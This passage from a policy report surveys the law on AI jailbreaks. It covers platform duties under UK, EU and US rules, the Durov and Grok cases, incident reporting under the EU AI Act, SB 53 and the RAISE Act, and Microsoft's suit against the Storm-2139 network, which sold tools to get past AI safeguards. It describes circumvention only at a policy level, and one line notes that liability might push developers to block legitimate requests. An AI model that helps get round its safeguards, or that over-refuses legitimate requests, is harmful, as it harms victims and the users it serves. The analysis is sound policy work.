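These provisions were not yet in force in late August 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, notes that only some parts of the act took effect on 29 June. Once the wider offence is in force, it should also expand what the Online Safety Act covers, because that act already lists the manual offence among its child-abuse offences. A service would then have to treat such a guide as priority illegal content. It might also have to report the guide to the National Crime Agency. Digital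 Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act* explains that certain services now have to send the agency reports of the child-abuse content they detect.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

US law requires much less of messaging services. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If someone finds a jailbreak on Discord and uses it to write a scam, the victim generally can't sue Discord for hosting the jailbreak. Section 230 also protects a service that removes material in good faith, so Discord could ban every jailbreak server without much legal risk.

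Section 230's protection has exceptions, notably for federal criminal law and intellectual property. Prosecutors could charge a company that knowingly took part in selling stolen access, but failing to remove a channel would probably not be enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had aided the group by leaving its content online. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, without relying on Section 230, because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had not consciously helped with the attack.

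Critics of Section 230 object that it leaves victims with nobody to sue, since the person who posted the instructions is often anonymous. Civil liberties groups defend it, arguing that services that could be sued over any post would delete whatever looked risky. Jailbreak research would be among the first things deleted, because a company's lawyers could not easily tell it from misuse.

The First Amendment limits what the government can do to someone who shares a jailbreak. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Posting a prompt on a forum rarely meets that test. But instructions differ somewhat from advocacy, and courts have allowed more regulation of them when the speaker means to help someone commit a crime.

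The best-known case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), about a book that explained how to work as a contract killer. A reader followed it and murdered three people. A federal appeals court allowed the victims' families to sue the publisher, which had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to assist criminals. Few people who share jailbreaks would concede that, so a plaintiff would have to prove their intent from what they wrote.

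Congress took a similar approach to bomb-making instructions. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the particular recipient plans to use it that way. The law might therefore cover a jailbreak shared in an extremist group for that purpose, but it would not cover the same jailbreak in a research paper.

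In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program to decrypt DVDs. That order rested on a copyright statute. AI safeguards mostly exist to prevent harmful answers, not to protect copyrighted works, so Congress would probably need to pass a new law before a court could issue a similar order against posting jailbreaks. A law that banned jailbreak instructions regardless of intent would face a serious constitutional challenge.

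### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The Take It Down Act became US law in May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, if that person did not consent to its publication. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The act treats realistic AI-made images like real photographs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rule.

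The rule applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, including messages. It exempts providers of email and internet access but does not expressly exempt encrypted messaging. It covers the images people make with a jailbroken generator but not the instructions for making them, even when both are posted in the same Telegram channel.

Digital rights groups, including the EFF, object that the short deadline will lead companies to remove lawful images without checking them. They also object that the act doesn't guarantee an appeal to the person who posted the image, and fear it could push encrypted services towards scanning messages. Supporters point out that a removal request must include a signature and a statement of good faith, and that victims suffer more with every hour an image stays online. On encrypted services, the act's effect will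 probably depend on whether someone in the chat reports the image.

A 48-hour deadline is slow for an image that goes viral. X took about 17 hours to suspend the account behind the widely viewed Taylor Swift post of 2024, which would have been well within the new deadline.

The UK has adopted the same time limit. UK Tech News' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) described the rule as already binding the day after the Crime and Policing Act became law. Since much of the act was to start later, services should check when this provision takes effect.

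### The case against Pavel Durov

French prosecutors have instead tried to hold the head of a messaging service personally responsible. Police arrested Durov at Le Bourget airport near Paris in August 2024. Investigating judges then placed him under formal investigation over allegations including complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions, complicity in distributing child abuse images, and refusal to give the authorities information. In French law, this step means that judges see serious evidence worth pursuing, but it is not a conviction and may not lead to a trial.

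The case was still open two years later, at the end of July 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Адвокат Дурова ответил на вопрос о расследовании дела во Франции* (2026). Российская газета's *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026) reports that magistrates questioned Durov for more than six hours that month, the fourth such session. His lawyers said afterwards that the investigation still had no evidence for the accusations. They have complained to French and European courts, according to Говорит Москва's *Павел Дуров провёл более шести часов на допросе в парижском суде*, which cites the news agency AFP.

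Durov's defenders argue that a founder should not be held responsible for crimes that strangers commit on a service with a billion users. The Paris prosecutor replies that the case is about Telegram's own conduct, in particular its almost complete failure to answer legal requests. On that account, the law requires an executive to cooperate with investigators, not to remove every illegal post. Investigators could make such a request about someone who sold stolen AI accounts on Telegram, but rarely about someone who only posted a jailbreak, because prosecutors would first need a crime to investigate.

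The arrest may have changed Telegram's behaviour more than any fine has. The company introduced its new policy on user data and carried out its mass removals of channels afterwards, but pressure from several governments at the time could also explain these changes.

Governments can also misuse personal liability. In July 2026, Russia charged Durov with aiding terrorism, alleging that Ukrainian spies had used Telegram to organise attacks, as The National's *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov with 'aiding terrorism'* (2026) reported. The French and Russian cases have little in common legally, but a founder who faces prison in two countries with opposing interests has to decide whose demands to satisfy.

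### Apple's removal of Telegram

The quickest intervention against Telegram came from Apple, which removed the app from its App Store in early August 2026 after saying it had found child sexual abuse material on the service. Mendes (2026), in *Telegram briefly pulled from the App Store over child sexual abuse material*, reported that the removal affected multiple countries. According to Centers (2026), in *The latest cybercrime turns security systems against you*, Telegram deleted the material and banned the user, and Apple restored the app the same day. People who already had Telegram could keep using it while it was off the store.

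Combs (2026) reported in *Telegram's Durov says 'extortionists' pushed Apple to remove messaging platform* that Durov complained Apple had acted before contacting Telegram. Durov also claimed that the material came from a "takedown extortionist", someone who threatens to get online communities removed unless their owners pay. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently. Durov's claim would not contradict Apple's account, because the material broke Apple's rules whoever posted it.

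Apple got a response within a day, while Ofcom's investigation into the same kind of material had been open for more than three months. But Apple didn't give Telegram a hearing first, and Telegram had no regulator or court to turn to in the meantime. If Durov is right about the extortion, people can also abuse this speed. A jailbreak seller could plant illegal images in a rival's channel and report them, and the service would have to act on them whatever else the channel contained.

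Apple is unlikely to use this power over jailbreak instructions, which are mostly legal and not clearly covered by its rules. The episode still matters indirectly, because a service that fears removal from the App Store will assign its moderators to abuse images before jailbreak instructions.

### The duties compared

| Duty | Does it reach jailbreak text? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU: act on reports of illegal content (DSA) | Only if another law makes the text illegal | Without undue delay; no fixed number of hours |
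| EU: assess and reduce systemic risks (very large platforms) | Possibly, even if the text is lawful | January 2027 for Reddit, then at least once a year |
| EU: remove terrorist content on an authority's order | Only instructions meant to help with terrorism, in public channels | One hour |
| UK: take down illegal content (Online Safety Act) | Only with reasonable grounds to infer an offence, such as supplying articles for fraud | Swiftly, once the service is aware |
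| UK: use approved detection technology after a notice from Ofcom | Potentially guides to making child abuse images, once the wider offence is in force; terrorist guides in public channels | Depends on the notice; none publicly known |
| UK: remove a "CSA image-generator" to avoid criminal liability | Possibly, if someone wrote the text for making such images | Promptly, once the service knows; not in force in late August 2026 |
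| US: Section 230 | Creates no duty to remove anything | None |
| US: Take It Down Act | No; intimate images only | 48 hours after a valid request |
| UK: removal of non-consensual intimate images | No; intimate images only | 48 hours after a valid report |

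## What law and policy ask of AI providers

None of the main AI laws requires a provider to patch every jailbreak. The EU and some US states mostly require providers of the most capable models to run a process for finding and handling dangerous failures, with no fixed deadline for a repair. The clearest duty to fix a jailbreak is a narrower EU rule about sexual images, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

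### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure.

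These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, as the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The office can now request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

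The act describes the duties in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. The code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the act. When the code came out in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Suppose a universal jailbreak for biological weapons appears in a public Telegram channel. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, a company that signed should already have tested its safeguards against jailbreaking, and its next tests must take into account that someone has got past them. The company must also monitor the model after release. The chapter suggests watching public forums and social media, running bug bounties and offering anonymous reporting channels, but these are only examples, so a company that never looks at Telegram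 does not necessarily break the code.

The chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaking but sets no maximum success rate for attacks or deadline for patches. The provider must decide whether the risk is still acceptable after a jailbreak, using criteria it wrote itself. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must strengthen the safeguards and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must also revise its safety report within a reasonable time and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

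This flexibility makes sense, because a fixed deadline would be too long for some jailbreaks and impossible to meet for others. But a provider with lax criteria can conclude that it has little to do. The AI Office can see those criteria and challenge them, though it does not appear to have taken public action over a jailbreak.

Most jailbreaks that people trade would not trigger any of these duties. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A prompt for writing scam emails does not clearly fall under any of them. The drafters also assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, which leaves out most companies that build a product on someone else's model.

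The chapter gives some testers better terms than the biology bounties do. A signatory may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer if publishing would materially increase the risk, and a company could easily argue that a jailbreak for biological weapons meets that condition.

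### When a provider has to report an incident

A shared jailbreak is not by itself a reportable incident in the EU, California or New York, because their reporting rules mainly cover harm that has already happened.

| Law | What a provider must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Serious harm to which the model contributed, directly or indirectly | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In force; the day counts come from the voluntary code |
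| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", including harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, on California's model | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

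Under the EU code, a jailbreak that could have led to serious harm but did not would be a "near miss". Providers must consider near misses when they reassess a model, but they don't have to report each one. If a jailbreak does lead to serious harm, the provider must eventually explain what people typed and which safeguards they bypassed. The AI Office may therefore first learn of a jailbreak after someone has used it to cause serious harm.

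The EU deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved, which could be months after the event. The provider will never learn this about many crimes, because victims can't tell, for example, which chatbot wrote a scam email.

California's threshold is much higher. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists harm from a catastrophic risk among the incidents a developer must report. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, such a risk must involve at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. If criminals used one jailbreak for 10,000 scams that each cost the victim $5,000, the total would be $50 million, a twentieth of the financial threshold. The 24-hour deadline, which the law firm Fisher Phillips describes, does not help with a leaked jailbreak either, because it applies only after a qualifying incident.

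SB 53 could still cover jailbreaks indirectly, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer whose framework promises to fix dangerous jailbreaks could break the law by ignoring one, and the state can fine the developer up to $1 million per violation.

Outsiders will find it hard to check how incident reporting works. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain the reports through public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services shares them with the legislature and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed, and will publish its first summary in 2027. The Institute for Law & AI says it is unclear what consequences a report will have.

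The New York deadline is shorter than California's, but it starts later in the process. The 72 hours run from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigates slowly therefore gets more time. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A company could provide all of that without including the jailbreak. The state attorney general enforces the act, and victims cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

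In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have required AI developers to report critical failures of their technical controls if the failures showed an increased risk of catastrophic harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well have qualified. The governor then negotiated amendments that narrowed the requirement and brought the law closer to California's. Regulators will receive fewer reports of jailbreaks that lead to no harm, but they will also learn less before anyone gets hurt.

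Illinois has joined the two states. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that in July the governor signed SB 315, which requires frontier developers to publish how they meet safety standards.

The main federal commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. President Trump's AI task force set this deadline to carry out the White House accord, which the president and the companies signed in September. An auditor might ask how a company handles jailbreaks, but the accord does not give the government legal power to punish a company that is slow to fix them. The government did force Claude Fable 5 offline in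 June, using export controls that were not written for jailbreaks.

### A duty to correct circumvention

The new EU rule goes further than any of these laws. In July 2026, after the Grok scandal, the EU amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

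The AI Act ban covers two kinds of system (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The first is a system intended to produce such images. The second is a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards, if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical modification. The provider of a general generator must have safeguards that prevent the images and "correct observed or reported misuse". The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, except for small companies, whose maximum is the lower of the two.

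The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that misuse includes getting around the safeguards. If a prompt that undresses people in photographs circulates on Telegram and someone reports it to the provider, the provider must therefore take reasonable steps to stop it working. Typing a prompt is not a technical modification, though retraining an open-weight model to produce such images probably is. The preamble also says that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the model.

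The regulation sets no deadline for the correction, and nobody knows yet how regulators will interpret "reasonable". Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Even so, a provider that sends only automated replies to reports of jailbreaks would struggle to argue that it corrects reported misuse.

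The ban also applies to "deployers" who use a system to make the images, including those who jailbreak a lawful one. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. So a seller who runs a wrapper would be covered, while a member of a Telegram group who makes images at home would usually face only national criminal law. The preamble allows legitimate testing of whether a system can produce child abuse material, if national law provides a defence.

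It is too early to judge the effect of the EU's ban on AI nudification. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began.

### Grok as a test of enforcement

Grok should have been an easier case for regulators than most jailbreaks because its images appeared publicly on X and people could get most of them without a jailbreak. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that at least 23,000 images showed child sexual abuse. X promised technical blocks in January, but WIRED still found dozens of sexual images of real women on Grok's website in June.

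Most of the official investigations had produced no known penalty by early December 2026:

| Authority | What it is examining | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, as the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires | Still open |
| Ofcom (UK) | Whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act | Opened in January 2026; no decision appears to be public |
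| Canada's privacy commissioner | xAI's handling of personal information | Found that xAI had not shown its safeguards to be effective |
| French prosecutors | Possible crimes by X and its managers | Still open, as far as is publicly known |

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest. Both blocked Grok within days of the scandal and later restored access. A block can put pressure on a company quickly, but it also cuts off lawful users.

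The EU case depends partly on whether X had to include Grok in its yearly risk assessments. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three reports, although it had built the chatbot into the platform. In one report, X described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so the company should have included it. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to leave their chatbots out of such reports.

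X has paid one large penalty under the DSA, but not for Grok. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 and accepted its proposed remedies in July 2026. The fine came about two years after the investigation opened. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

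When Ofcom began investigating X over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, X promised consequences for anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). This puts the responsibility on users but doesn't explain why the safeguards failed to stop so many of them. Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to a press report that Vergnolle cites.

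Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to increase X's value. If they could prove this, the slow repair would look like a business decision rather than a technical failure.

Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing rules. The DSA might have been enough for Grok on X, but it would not have covered a small nudification site, because its duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines. The new ban applies to providers of any size, but it will do little if regulators take years to enforce it.

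The possible cost may still influence the company. In its stock-market listing documents, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reported. That is nearly four times X's DSA fine.

### What providers can do about distributors

A provider can close the account of someone who shares jailbreaks and sue them for breach of its terms of use, but only if that person is a customer. The administrator of a Telegram channel who only reposts other people's prompts may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

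In July 2026, xAI sued a user for the first time. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that the company accuses a man in South Carolina of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. xAI is also defending itself against lawsuits that seek to hold it responsible for what Grok generates. The claims against the user and against xAI could both be right, since a user can break the law with a product whose safeguards were inadequate.

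The most informative case against distributors is Microsoft's lawsuit over a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three groups of people: creators who built tools to get past AI safeguards, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made images with them. The sellers supplied detailed instructions for producing forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities, so they were distributing jailbreak instructions together with access to the model.

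Microsoft filed the case in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, against ten unnamed people. *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin, reports that the company later named developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of criminal investigations, according to The Record.

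CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists six legal grounds. Most would be difficult to use against a person who posts a jailbreak and does nothing else:

| Legal ground | What it protects | Would it cover someone who only posts a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Computers, against unauthorised access | Probably not; the defendants allegedly used stolen API keys |
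| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Technical measures that control access to copyrighted works | Doubtful; the provider would have to show that its safeguards do this |
| Lanham Act | Trademarks | Only if the person misuses the provider's name or brand |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | The public and businesses, against organised patterns of crime | Not without other crimes |
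| Trespass to chattels (Virginia law) | Property, including computers, against interference | Probably not |
| Tortious interference (Virginia law) | Contracts and business relationships | Possibly, if the person persuades customers to break their contracts |

The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Microsoft says that members of the network then began to blame one another and that some posted its lawyers' personal details online. There seems to be no public final judgment, so it is unclear whether a court would accept all six grounds. Even if Microsoft wins, it may struggle to collect damages from people in several countries.

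The seizure probably hurt the sellers more than any damages would, because it left them unable to serve customers. A lawsuit like this is too slow and expensive to use against the hundreds of people who each share one jailbreak. It suits a small number of organised sellers, especially those who also steal access.

### The dispute over liability

If victims could sue an AI provider for harm caused with a jailbreak, the provider would have a financial reason to fix jailbreaks quickly, but it might also have a reason not to learn about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a record of them could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

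Under US rules of evidence, a plaintiff in federal court generally can't use a company's later repair, such as a patch for a jailbreak, to prove that the company was negligent. But the plaintiff can use an earlier report to show that the company knew about the danger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with no channel for reporting jailbreaks has a 10% chance each year of a jailbreak that causes $100 million in damage. Victims would win one case in five, because they can rarely show that the company knew. Its expected cost is $2 million a year. Now suppose it opens a channel and fixes enough jailbreaks to halve the risk to 5%, but its records let victims win four cases in five. Its expected cost rises to $4 million a year. The channel would save the company money only if it reduced the risk below 2.5%, although the public would benefit from any reduction. If victims won equally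 often with or without the records, any reduction would also save the company money.

SB 3444, a bill debated in Illinois in 2026, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" if the developers had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill defined these harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or a criminal's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (Quartz, 2026).

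OpenAI supported SB 3444 and said its approach focused on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems. Anthropic appears to have favoured a competing bill, SB 3261. Fortune (2026) reports that SB 3261 set a lower threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, and would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar for companies and was unlikely to pass.

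Both companies did, however, testify in favour of a separate Illinois safety bill, CNHI reported. That bill was apparently the one that became SB 315. Neither of the liability bills seems to have become law.

Under SB 3444's recklessness standard, a company that received a detailed report of a biological weapons jailbreak and ignored it for months might have lost its protection. That would have given companies good reason to act on the reports they read. But a company that never received the report could have said it had not knowingly taken a risk. The bill would have been safer if it had also required companies to accept and record reports.

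Supporters of limited liability can argue that no provider can stop every jailbreak, and that a developer facing unlimited claims might withhold useful models or block far more legitimate requests. Critics reply that publishing a safety plan is too little to require in exchange for protection against claims over a disaster, especially if nobody checks whether the plan works. Both concerns are reasonable, and a law could address them by protecting companies that can show they investigated reports and fixed serious jailbreaks promptly.

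Lawmakers have taken smaller steps to make reporting less risky. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In New York, the governor's changes let a company state which parts of an incident were outside its control (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). California exempts its reports from public records requests. However, these rules mainly cover official incident reports, and a jailbreak that has not yet caused harm rarely leads to one. The rules do not protect an email from someone who has found a jailbreak.

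The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, reduces the advantage to a provider of not knowing about a jailbreak. It treats software as a product, and a victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that results from a missing safety update if the update was within its control, as a patch to a hosted model clearly is. The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which will be difficult when a criminal used the jailbreak in a private conversation.
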